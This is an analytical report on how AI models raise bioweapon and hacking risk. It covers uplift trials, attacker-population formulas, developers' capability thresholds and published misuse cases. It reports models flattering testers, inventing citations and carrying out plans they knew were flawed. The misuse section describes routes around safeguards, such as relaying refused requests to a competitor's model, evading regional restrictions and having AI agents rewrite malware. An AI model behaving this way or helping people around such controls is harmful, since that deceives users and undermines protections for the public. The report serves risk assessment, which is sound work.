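Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a tabletop exercise, in which participants made plans but did not carry them out. Six PhD biologists each worked with an expert in using language models. Three specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on the disease in question, and three were general microbiologists. Each pair had 16 hours to use Mythos 5 to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken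 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Anthropic concludes that the model seems to have cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but the exercise supports this only weakly. If the two kinds of pair were equally good and luck alone determined the ranking, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. The result fits Anthropic's conclusion, but with only six pairs the exercise could easily have missed a moderate specialist advantage. The specialists would probably have won without AI, given their expertise, but this is an assumption because no group worked without the model. Every biologist was also paired with a skilled AI user, which makes the stand-in considerably stronger than a lone generalist.

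| Study | Participants | Baseline | Task | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet without AI | Five harmless laboratory tasks | 156 hours over eight weeks | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices | Internet without AI | Eight sets of written and computing problems | Up to 13 hours for the longest problems | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
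| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | 21 biologists | Internet only (11 people) | Virology protocol on paper | 16 hours within four days | 5.6 critical failures with the model |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | 28 PhD biologists | Internet only (6 people) | The same protocol | 16 hours within three days | 6.6 critical failures with Opus 4.6, 4.3 with Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Six pairs of a PhD biologist and an AI expert | None, as every pair had the model | Crop protection plan on paper | 16 hours | Two of three generalist pairs beat every specialist pair |

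### What the participants lack

None of these participants wanted to hurt anyone, and a person with a strong motive may behave very differently from a student with a summer job. Such a person could study every evening, continue past eight weeks, pay a technician or buy help on a black market, all of which the Active Site rules excluded. Righetti thinks the trial may underestimate what models can do in real use, because many participants were slow to learn how to use them. In the model group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Other people may also build tools around a model in the months after its release.

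Unlike the participants, though, real attackers have to obtain materials and equipment without attracting attention, and they may fear arrest. The students were also fairly persistent, attending 37 of the 39 sessions on average. It is hard to know whether real attackers' advantages over the participants outweigh these obstacles, and the answer will vary from one attacker to another.

One reply to this criticism is that if both groups are less determined than an attacker, both will do worse, but the difference between them may still be about right. This is true only if determination adds equally to success with and without a model, and there are reasons to doubt that. In the Active Site trial, the model group got further through most tasks than the internet group but didn't complete more of the core sequence. With another two months, the model group might have turned that lead into completed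 tasks, or the internet group might have caught up.

A second reply is to recruit people stronger than the attacker. If PhD biologists with an unguarded model can't write a working protocol in 16 hours, a beginner is unlikely to do it in the same time. OpenAI's researchers reasoned similarly when they had experts fine-tune gpt-oss to estimate an upper bound on the help a novice could get. The method gives an upper bound on the weaker attacker's success rate, but not on uplift, which can be larger for a beginner than for a biologist. A failure by the stronger group is also not very reassuring if the real attacker has far more time.

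The tasks are stand-ins too, because no ethics board would approve a trial in which people try to make a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring tasks on several dimensions to measure how similar a safe task is to a dangerous one. Researchers would then check that performance on the safe task predicts performance on other safe tasks at a similar distance. Their example standard would require the safe task to explain more than a quarter of the variation in results. That is better than intuition, but it could leave nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and nobody can check the prediction on the dangerous task itself.

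### Small groups and rare successes

Vaccaro and colleagues criticise developers' uplift studies for having too few participants, inconsistent methods and sometimes no control group. The later Anthropic studies have some of the same weaknesses. In a chemistry trial for Mythos 5, seven PhD chemists had the model and only three worked without it. In two other exercises, participants with a model drafted scenarios for catastrophic attacks, and Anthropic describes no comparison group for either. The graders' finding that all the plans had serious gaps is useful, but participants' own reports of how much the model helped are weak evidence of uplift. An expert who tested Mythos Preview warned that a model may seem most helpful in fields where the user can't recognise its errors.

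To make the studies more comparable, Vaccaro and colleagues propose three groups: people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. They would express uplift as a ratio:

*U* = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, *U* is infinite, and they treat this as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new ability. The idea is sensible, but it needs a large control group. If 10% of people could succeed without AI, the chance that nobody in a control group of six succeeds is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so researchers would often mistake an existing ability for a new one.

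They also want researchers to decide beforehand which effect would be worrying, and to recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If a study then finds no significant difference, they want the researchers to test whether the data rule out that effect. The Active Site trial's interval for the core tasks ends at 2.62, so it excludes a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect. It doesn't exclude a doubling, so someone who thinks that doubling a novice's chances would be unacceptable can't cite the trial as evidence of safety.

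Even a much larger trial could easily miss rare successes. If none of the 77 people in the model group had completed the core tasks, the true success rate could still have been almost 4%. Trials also measure average performance, but an attack needs only one unusually talented or patient person. How much such people matter depends on how many would try, which a trial can't measure. Researchers can still describe their best performers separately, as Anthropic does when it reports the best protocol as well as the average.

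### Models that outdate the trial

Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The researchers gave participants two of them, GPT-5 partway through and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. By the time the paper appeared, six months after the final session, the models it tested belonged to an earlier generation. By November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues had found that newer models had overcome some of the errors that held participants back.

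The novices change as well. People are getting more used to working with AI, so someone recruited under the same rules in 2027 will probably ask better questions than the students did in 2025. Repeating the trial with identical rules would therefore test a somewhat different attacker.

Righetti proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year, separately from the release schedule, and using quicker tests for models released in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than his estimate of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions. He thinks finding skilled people to run trials is harder than funding the trials. He also wants researchers to start designing trials of expert teams now, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define than success at a known procedure.

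Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using old trials to forecast the results of new ones. Researchers would fit an equation that relates uplift to a model's scores on several standard tests, then apply it to each new model and run another human trial only if the forecast was worrying. This could work well for written tasks, which are cheap to repeat. It is premature for laboratory work, because there are too few large trials to fit an equation, and the Active Site trial found little benefit from models that had outscored experts on tests.

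Running trials after release also assumes that the developer can respond if a trial finds more uplift than expected. A company that controls access to its model can strengthen the safeguards, and Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He accepts that this reasoning fails for irreversible releases. A developer that plans to publish model weights would need the trial results before release.

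## Weighing novices against experts by number, success and harm

An uplift trial can estimate how much a model helps people like its participants, but not how many such people would attempt an attack or how much harm they would do. Some risk analysts therefore divide possible attackers into classes, estimate the risk the model adds through each class, and sum the results, rather than pick a single reference adversary.

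### The population formula

If *a* now stands for a class of attackers instead of one person, the calculation is

added harm per year = Σ *N*(*a*) × uplift(*a*) × *H*(*a*)

*N*(*a*) is the number of attackers in the class who would try in a given year. Uplift(*a*) is, as before, the rise in each attacker's chance of success. *H*(*a*) is the average harm from a successful attack, in deaths or dollars. Σ sums the products over all classes.

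Some invented numbers show how the terms interact:

| | Novices | Expert teams |
|---|---|---|
| Number who try in a year | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of success without the model | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Chance of success with the model | 1 in 100,000 | 2% |
| Added successes per year | 0.009 | 0.1 |

The model makes a novice ten times as likely to succeed and an expert team twice as likely, but it adds about eleven times as many successful attacks by expert teams as by novices. A developer that compared only the multiples would wrongly focus on novices. An extra 0.1 successes a year means one extra successful attack per decade, on average.

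Suppose that later models keep helping novices while expert teams stay at 2%. Novices would add more successful attacks than the experts once their chance of success with AI passed about 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 1,000, they would add about one a year, ten times as many as the experts. No realistic trial could detect when novices overtake experts. To be 95% confident that a novice's chance is below 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 participants with the model, none of whom succeeded, and the largest laboratory trial so far had 77 participants.

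Harm can change the ranking again. If a novice's attack kills 100 people on average and an expert team's kills 10,000, the model adds 0.9 expected deaths a year through novices and 1,000 through experts, and the two are equal only once novices' chance of success reaches about 1%. But experts' successes could also be less harmful on average, because many expert teams work for states, which may build a weapon and never use it. If this makes an expert success only a tenth as harmful as a novice's, the two classes start almost equal in expected harm.

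The formula also assumes that the model changes only the chance of success. A model could also lead more people to attempt an attack, or make a successful attack more harmful. To include those effects, an analyst has to calculate total expected harm with the model and subtract the total without it.

### An estimate for lone attackers in biology

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put numbers into a formula of this kind for one threat, an individual or very small group who engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. The estimate compares the present with a hypothetical future in which AI coaches people through laboratory work and attack planning. In that future, a trial would find that an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees could make a virus as complex as influenza.

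| Before and after the AI | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | People with science or engineering degrees | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Number per million of these who would try in a year | 0.3, then 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
| Capable people who try in a year | 0.009, then 0.018 | 0.006, then 0.132 | 0.002, then 0.04 |

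The last row is the product of the other three. It leaves out the chance that someone catches or stops the attacker, which stays the same in Righetti's central estimates. PhDs are the largest group of capable attackers before the AI, but people with ordinary science degrees account for nearly three-quarters of the increase.

Righetti estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, after allowing for interrupted attacks and viruses that fail to spread. That comes to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, before any new safeguards. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimate was a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

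Righetti's estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year with the AI. The 10-point rise is an assumption that defines the scenario, and the Active Site trial found no such rise with the models of mid-2025. The numbers of people who would try are mostly judgement, because so few attacks of this kind have occurred. If only a tenth as many science graduates tried, their share of the increase would drop from nearly three-quarters to about a fifth. The estimate also excludes states and larger terrorist groups, so it covers only some of the classes in the full sum.

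Comparing novices and experts by their number, chance of success and potential harm is more useful than arguing about whether novices or experts matter, because someone who disagrees can say which number they think is wrong and recalculate.

### The case for putting novices first

There are far more novices than experts, so even a small rise in each novice's chance of success can add up. AI companies have mostly built their biology thresholds around novices. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares six companies' frameworks and finds that, with slight variations, they assess whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The companies fully agreed only on the importance of measuring help for low-skilled attackers, but several also had thresholds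 for helping people with PhDs or moderately resourced state programmes.

The low-skilled person in these frameworks may have more technical training than the average member of the public. Anthropic's threshold at the time described people with a basic scientific or technical background, funding and up to a year of time. OpenAI's described anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Both groups resemble Righetti's science graduates, who already have a much better chance of succeeding than the average adult.

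Agreement among companies is only weak evidence that novices account for most of the risk, because the companies agreed only on what to test, and Frontier Model Forum gives no calculation comparing the risk from each class of attacker. It also warns that information alone may not be enough, since an attacker still needs a laboratory and materials. It recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards.

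A better argument for focusing on novices is that safeguards can do more about them. A filter that blocks instructions for known weapons hinders legitimate researchers relatively little if it targets only what a beginner would need. A trained biologist's questions look much more like ordinary research, so blocking them would harm science more. This is a reason to build safeguards against novices first, whichever group accounts for more of the expected harm.

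### The case for putting experts first

An expert who can already do nine of the ten steps in an attack needs help with only one, knows which questions to ask a model, and can recognise a wrong answer. On this view, a developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial will learn about the danger late, because experts may have been benefiting from the same model ability for years.

Past attackers fit this argument reasonably well. The FBI concluded that a senior biodefence researcher at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate training in science. But these cases come from a period when novices had no chance of succeeding, so they can't show who would attack if a model removed the need for training.

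Experts may not gain first in every task. In Anthropic's small crop-protection exercise, two pairs that included a general microbiologist beat every pair with a specialist when all pairs had the model. The argument is most convincing for people with some training and a particular gap, such as a biologist who has never worked with viruses.

Even where AI helps experts first, novices may add more risk in the long run. In the invented example, novices add more risk than expert teams once their chance of success passes 1 in 10,000. A developer could therefore test experts for early warning and still expect most of the eventual danger to come from novices.

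### How far inexperience protects

Much of the disagreement is about how long a beginner would remain a beginner. Jia and colleagues think people overrate inexperience as a barrier because "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate how long each takes to acquire:

| Skill | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting and sterile work | Days with supervision, weeks without |
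| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to different equipment, scale or organisms | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgement is a real barrier, except on the simplest harmful route, but add that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error. They note that US institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems.

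These figures are good evidence that basic laboratory skills are common, but weaker evidence about a person working alone, because students have teachers, working equipment and colleagues who notice mistakes. They mainly show that many people fall between the untrained novice and the expert. In Righetti's estimate, most of the added risk also comes from people in that middle group.

The history of weapons programmes supports the opposite view. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), argues that documents can't fully transfer the necessary knowledge, because much of it belongs to teams who have worked together for a long time. When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant at Stepnogorsk, the staff needed years to get production working, even with the protocols and help from experienced colleagues. Attempts by Aum Shinrikyo's scientists to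 use anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no known casualties. A lone novice with a chatbot should have more trouble than these well-funded groups with trained scientists.

This is a strong argument against assuming that good instructions lead to a working weapon, but it has two limits. First, the Soviet programme aimed to produce weapons in quantity, which is harder than succeeding once in a laboratory. Second, none of these groups had a tool that could answer questions about a failed experiment at any hour. Diagnosing failures is near the bottom of Jia and colleagues' table, so a model that did it well would weaken the barrier that both sides take most seriously.

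Neither side can yet give a reliable probability for its view. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) named tacit knowledge and the variability of biological data among the things that make uplift hard to quantify. The Active Site trial gave some support to each side.

### Who has misused models so far

Developers can also look at who actually misuses their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers in its hacking cases had very different backgrounds:

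- A Russian-speaking operator, whose methods resemble those of a known state espionage group, targeted more than 20 organisations. AI agents rewrote the operator's malware whenever security products recognised it.
- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network devices in a month.
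- Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole data from many companies. In one breach they went from first access to bulk theft within hours.
- A lone French-speaking hacktivist pursued 42 targets, including political parties and media outlets, and got inside at least 14.

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and that the main difference between states and smaller groups is now what they want. The clearest example is the hacktivist, who alone ran a campaign that would previously have needed a team. But nobody knows what this person could have done without AI. Someone who sets up a custom scanner to find stolen access keys may already have been a capable programmer. The case is good evidence that AI lets one person do more work, but much weaker evidence that it turns a beginner into an expert.

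None of the hacking cases depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing. People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results, while AI did much of the work in between.

Anthropic expects more attackers, from individuals to organised groups, to adopt automated attack tools, some of which anyone can download. That would raise both *N* and the chance of success in the population formula. It wouldn't settle the dispute over novices and experts, because the extra attacks could come from new, unskilled attackers or from experienced criminals attacking more targets each.

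The five biology cases, by contrast, all involved working scientists rather than novices. One was planning experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals, and another was redesigning toxins for a national research programme. The scientists got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and some obscured what they were working on. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and all of the research could have had legitimate uses.

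These five cases show that trained people with laboratories want frontier models enough to evade controls. That supports including experts in a threat model but doesn't show that experts are more likely than novices to attack. Anthropic's biology filter aims to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, so a novice whom it stopped at the first request would be unlikely to become a published case. The company also searched specifically for activity linked to adversarial states, and in 30 days of data it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

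### What detection misses

A developer sees only the traffic that passes through its own service, and it can't always tell who sent it. The hacktivist used stolen keys for a month, and the requests were mixed with those of the keys' legitimate owners. Others bought access through resellers that served many unrelated customers from one account. An illegal buyer of military goods made requests for quotes and supplier lists that looked like ordinary office work.

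One platform that served virologists combined several of these methods. It reached Claude through a service that retained no data, and its developers added a feature that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. A single company's records would show only part of such a user's activity, and no developer sees what someone does with an open-weight model on their own computer.

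It is hard to know whether Anthropic's published cases undercount novices or experts more. Anthropic notes that openly stated malicious intent often indicates an unsophisticated user, because skilled users know how to make their requests look legitimate, so detection should miss more experts. But the company published its most notable cases rather than typical ones, and skilled operations are more likely to be notable. The cases also exclude novices who gave up after a refusal, or who received help and never acted on it.

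An analyst can therefore use the published cases to prove that a class of misuser exists, but not to estimate *N*(*a*) by counting the cases in each class. The absence of novices from five biology cases is very weak evidence about how many novices have tried.

### Nine models of cyber risk

Hacking is better suited than biology to estimates across a population of attackers, because attacks are common and companies record some of the damage. But hacking evaluations have mostly measured only what a model can do. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that a risk assessment must also include how many attackers will adopt a capability, how often they will use it and how much damage will result.

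Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as an example. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022 and a language model can write a convincing email in seconds. Another organisation's count fell sharply after a provider of free web domains closed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing emails probably wasn't what had been limiting the scammers. A model can be very good at one step of an attack and still add little risk if a different step is the bottleneck.

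In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate all the factors together. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by an amateur in RAND's lowest class, OC1, to espionage by a leading state in OC5. For each they calculated

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

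Their model of ransomware against small companies, for example, assumes that without useful AI, ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, which is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into the network, gaining higher privileges and encrypting the files. A success costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the total is about $102 million a year.

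The researchers then estimated how AI would change each factor. They used two sets of hacking tasks to measure AI ability, and asked experts to estimate the factors if attackers had AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine security experts did this for the small-company ransomware model, in two rounds with a discussion in between. That process takes weeks or months, so for the other eight models the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

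In seven of the nine models, late-2025 AI increased expected damage. Amateur phishing had the largest relative increase, but Murray and colleagues found no consistent tendency for AI to help weaker or stronger attackers more. No single factor explained most of the increases, and in some models the rise in the number of attackers mattered more than the rise in their success.

Expected damage fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, for two reasons. The simulated experts thought the AI of the time might hinder skilled attackers, and they gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages. The fall therefore does not show that AI makes these attackers less dangerous.

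The uncertainty is about as large as in Righetti's work. For small-company ransomware with late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' 90% range was roughly $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. Human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons more than ten times larger. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Human judgement also had problems. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

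The models also can't be used to compare novices with experts directly, because the type of attack changes along with the attacker. Comparing amateur phishing with state espionage, for example, doesn't isolate the effect of skill. To do that, researchers would have to model novices and experts attempting the same attack on the same kind of target.

Murray and colleagues also left out the cases in which novices might change most. They excluded amateurs who attack critical infrastructure because such attacks were unrealistic at the time. They acknowledge that their method struggles with attacks that nobody in a given class of attacker currently attempts. If the baseline is zero, experts can't estimate AI's effect as a multiple of it and have to guess an absolute number instead. A model built from past attacks will therefore tend to omit novices until some of them have succeeded.

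The estimates assume that attackers can use all of the AI's abilities and that defenders don't respond. Better safeguards or faster repairs would lower the estimates, while more capable models would raise them. Models have improved a great deal since the researchers ran their final simulations in October 2025.

### When skilled attackers are no longer scarce

Many organisations have relied on a shortage of skilled attackers without writing it into their threat models. Irregular calls this assumption "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees may have survived with mediocre security because the people able to break in had more valuable targets. Its safety depended on a small *N* for experts. AI can let those experts carry out more attacks, even if there are no more of them.

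This could happen well before AI can run a whole attack alone. Irregular argues that a model only has to speed up the steps where attackers usually have to wait for a specialist, such as finding a flaw or writing the code to exploit it. The attacker can then move on to the next target sooner.

In the invented example, suppose AI lets each of the ten expert teams attack ten targets a year instead of one, with the same 2% chance of success each time. They would succeed twice a year on average, compared with 0.1 times before they had the model. The added risk from experts would rise from 0.1 to 1.9 successes a year, and novices would need about a 1 in 500 chance of success to match it. Cheap AI can therefore strengthen the case for worrying about experts, although people usually cite it as a reason to worry about novices.

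It can also do the opposite if it gives a novice most of an expert's abilities. The thousand novices would then belong in the expert column of the table, and their number would outweigh every other factor. Which effect is larger depends on how much skill the attacker still has to supply. Anthropic's hacking cases include experienced groups doing more and individuals doing what once took a team, so both effects may already be under way.

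AI has done less to relieve the shortage of capable attackers in biology than in hacking. A hacker can run copies of an AI agent against a hundred networks at once, but a biologist can't copy a laboratory, and each attempt takes materials and weeks of work. A developer can therefore still give some weight to the small number of people with the skills and facilities for a biological attack. It has much less reason to assume that expert hackers are too busy elsewhere to attack a small company.

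## How the named attacker changes the verdict on a model

AI companies rarely publish risk estimates for a whole population of attackers. Most publish a safety framework with capability thresholds and describe the attacker in a phrase or two within each threshold, and whether a model counts as dangerous can depend on that description.

### Twelve developers' descriptions

Zhang collected every description of an attacker from the frameworks that twelve developers had in force on 21 April 2026, covering hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main ones, shortened, are:

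| Developer | Weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | Non-experts and experts | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Amazon | Someone who isn't an expert in the subject | A moderately skilled person |
| Microsoft | People with a STEM education, and experts with PhDs | From low-skilled people to well-resourced experts |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill, and well-resourced groups with high skill | None, but a comparison with expert teams' speed |
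| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, and moderately resourced teams backed by experts | None |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background, and experts | "Unilateral actors" and professional hackers |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology | "A determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Well-resourced states |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia, xAI | None | None |

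Magic, a start-up that makes coding models, gives the fullest description of the attacker. Its example of a dangerous model would give an undergraduate a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Testers could almost turn this into an experiment, but they would still have to decide whether the student works alone and which laws they would break. The description dates from July 2024, and the other tools available to such a student have improved a great deal since then.

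The shorter labels are hard to compare. Microsoft gives a STEM education as an example of medium skill, while Anthropic gives an undergraduate STEM degree as an example of a basic technical background, so the same graduate could be a medium-skill attacker in one framework and a weak one in the other. Zhang asks what makes somebody an expert and where the line between low and medium skill falls, which most of the frameworks don't specify.

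Several of these companies nevertheless want their tests to be realistic. Meta aims to model competent, motivated attackers and to account for their money and access to computing, materials and laboratories. Microsoft and OpenAI want testers to put as much effort into elicitation as real attackers would. Zhang objects that nobody can check whether a test is realistic until the attacker is specified, and gives the example of how many attempts a model should get at a task. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has about a 10% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and about an 87% chance in a hundred. The first figure might be reassuring and the second alarming, and which one applies depends on how much time and money the attacker has.

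How a company describes the attacker can also affect how well it guards its model. Google DeepMind expects people with low to medium resources to gain the most from a model's help with weapons, and thinks they are unlikely to be as good at stealing model weights as groups in RAND's OC3 class. It could not have made this argument if it had named a state as the attacker.

Open-weight developers have the most to gain from a careful description of the attacker, because they can't recall a model after misjudging who would use it. Yet Zhang notes that major ones such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not made this kind of disclosure. Z.AI, whose framework with Concordia AI distinguishes four kinds of user, is an exception.

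The table's Anthropic row is out of date. Anthropic has revised its policy three times since Zhang's survey, and in May 2026 it rewrote its threshold for novel weapons.

### Three wordings of one threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons, and its attacker is a person or group with a basic technical background. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic has worded it in three ways:

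| In force from | Attacker | What the model must do | Severity of the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | "Moderately resourced state programs" | "Substantially uplift" their ability to develop weapons | – |
| February 2026 | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "Significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 |
| May 2026 | "A well-resourced team" | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that the team would otherwise need | Damage "comparable to or worse than" that of COVID-19 |

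The first wording comes from the policy history on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), where the summary doesn't mention severity. The second comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and is unchanged in the April revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026).

The third is still in force, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), whose footnotes describe the attacker much more specifically. The team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top international programmes. The scarce experts are world-leading specialists, of whom there might be hundreds. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to design, test, produce and spread a weapon, when with only the best AI models of 2023 the team would have had to recruit one of those specialists.

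The May revision raised one requirement and lowered another. Consider two imaginary models:

- The first halves the time that an expert team needs to develop something far worse than COVID-19, but the team still can't do without its leading specialist. This model would probably cross the February threshold but not the May one.
- The second lets a team without a leading specialist develop something about as bad as COVID-19 and nothing worse. It would cross the May threshold but not the February one.

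The revision is therefore not simply a weakening. But models will probably speed up experts before they can replace them, so a real model is more likely to resemble the first hypothetical model. The severity clause is hard to apply, because nobody can safely measure how much damage a weapon that doesn't exist would do. In practice, the change from helping experts to replacing them probably matters more, and models will likely cross the threshold later because of it.

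Anthropic says it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". It doesn't explain further in the changelog, but its February *Risk Report* (2026) suggests what the difficulty was. Anthropic admitted there that this threat was inherently hard to connect to tests of a model's abilities, and that it hadn't yet worked out which kinds of AI help would matter most. It also compared a model's possible role in a weapons project to that of a team of world-class experts who help with hypotheses and designs. The May wording uses that comparison as the threshold.

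### Opus 4.6: the same verdict with different confidence

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a few weeks before the wording changed for the first time. Zhang reads the model's system card as an admission that Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes. In the sentence Zhang quotes, Anthropic makes a slightly weaker claim, that a "clear rule-out" of the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". Later that month, Anthropic applied the new wording in its risk report. It concluded that the model couldn't significantly help expert-backed teams and rated the risk as low, with substantial uncertainty.

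These two statements are compatible because one is about confidence and the other is a best guess. The mixed evidence supported both. Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on questions about creative biological engineering, while people with PhDs scored 0.14, and it passed the upper mark on three of six computational biology tasks. But biologists who used the model to write a virology protocol averaged far more critical errors than the 1.8 that Anthropic had set as enough to rule out the threshold. Specialists who tried to get weapons ideas from the model found that it helped them research faster and more broadly, but didn't consistently produce original insights. They also reported flattery, overconfidence and invented citations.

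Whether this is "significant help" depends on what the attacker lacks. Faster literature reviews could help a state programme that is short of staff, but would do little for one that is short of ideas. The question would have been easier to answer under the May wording, because a model with poor judgement and few original ideas clearly could not replace a world-leading specialist.

Anthropic removed some training data to make Opus 4.6 less dangerous, but it thinks a sophisticated attacker who had the weights could plausibly undo this by fine-tuning. The attackers in the CB-2 threshold are among the people most likely to have that skill. Anthropic's tests may therefore have understated what the model could do for those attackers, though not what it could do for a student using it in a chat window.

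### Mythos 5: below the threshold but useful to expert teams

The choice of wording matters much more for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged in its system card that the model doesn't cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also concluded that Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success".

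Several results besides the crop-protection exercise, in which generalists had mostly beaten specialists, supported the conclusion that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. The model did well at predicting which modified virus shells, of a harmless kind used in gene therapy, would assemble correctly. Misleading training data had worsened earlier models' predictions, but it didn't worsen Mythos 5's. On an RNA design task, one of the model's eight attempts beat the best of 57 people from the top of the American job market in that field. Several of the experts who tested the model for weapons-related help said it had done work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

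Anthropic gave more weight to two weaknesses. Mythos 5 recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced anything that reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgement, and sometimes carried out a plan after detecting flaws in it. A real specialist would be valuable largely for avoiding these failures, so the weaknesses are good evidence that the model can't fully replace one. They are much weaker evidence that it can't help a team that already has a specialist, who can discard the bad ideas and correct the plan.

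Anthropic's chemistry testers similarly found that people got more out of the model when they had more expertise in their subject and in using the model. Anthropic also reports that performance dropped quickly when users steered the model badly. A trained team may therefore gain more from Mythos 5 than a beginner, but under the May wording that gain counts only if the model replaces the specialist.

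The table compares the verdicts under each wording. Anthropic reached some of them itself, and the others are inferences from its evidence.

| Model | March 2025 wording | February 2026 wording | May 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Hard to rule out (Anthropic, as Zhang reads it) | Below (Anthropic) | Below (inferred) |
| Mythos 5 | Probably above (inferred) | Probably above, if the weapon is severe enough (inferred) | Below, near the border (Anthropic) |
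| Mythos 5.1 | Probably above (inferred) | As for Mythos 5 (inferred) | Below (Anthropic) |

The inference for Mythos 5 is fairly strong under the first wording. A state weapons programme with scientists is a well-resourced expert team, or close to one, and a model probably couldn't materially raise its chances of success without substantially uplifting its ability to develop weapons. The inference is less clear under the February wording, for two reasons. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the weapons it means would do far more damage than COVID-19. Its finding is also about well-resourced teams, and a moderately resourced team might be worse at getting good work out of the model.

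### What the verdict on Mythos 5 changed in practice

The verdict made less difference to ordinary users than the table suggests. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but thought it might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. As a precaution, it released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5 with new filters that restrict access to frontier biology research, and planned to give vetted users fuller access. These filters did roughly what Anthropic's policy calls for when a model crosses CB-2, which is to extend existing protections to more uses of the model.

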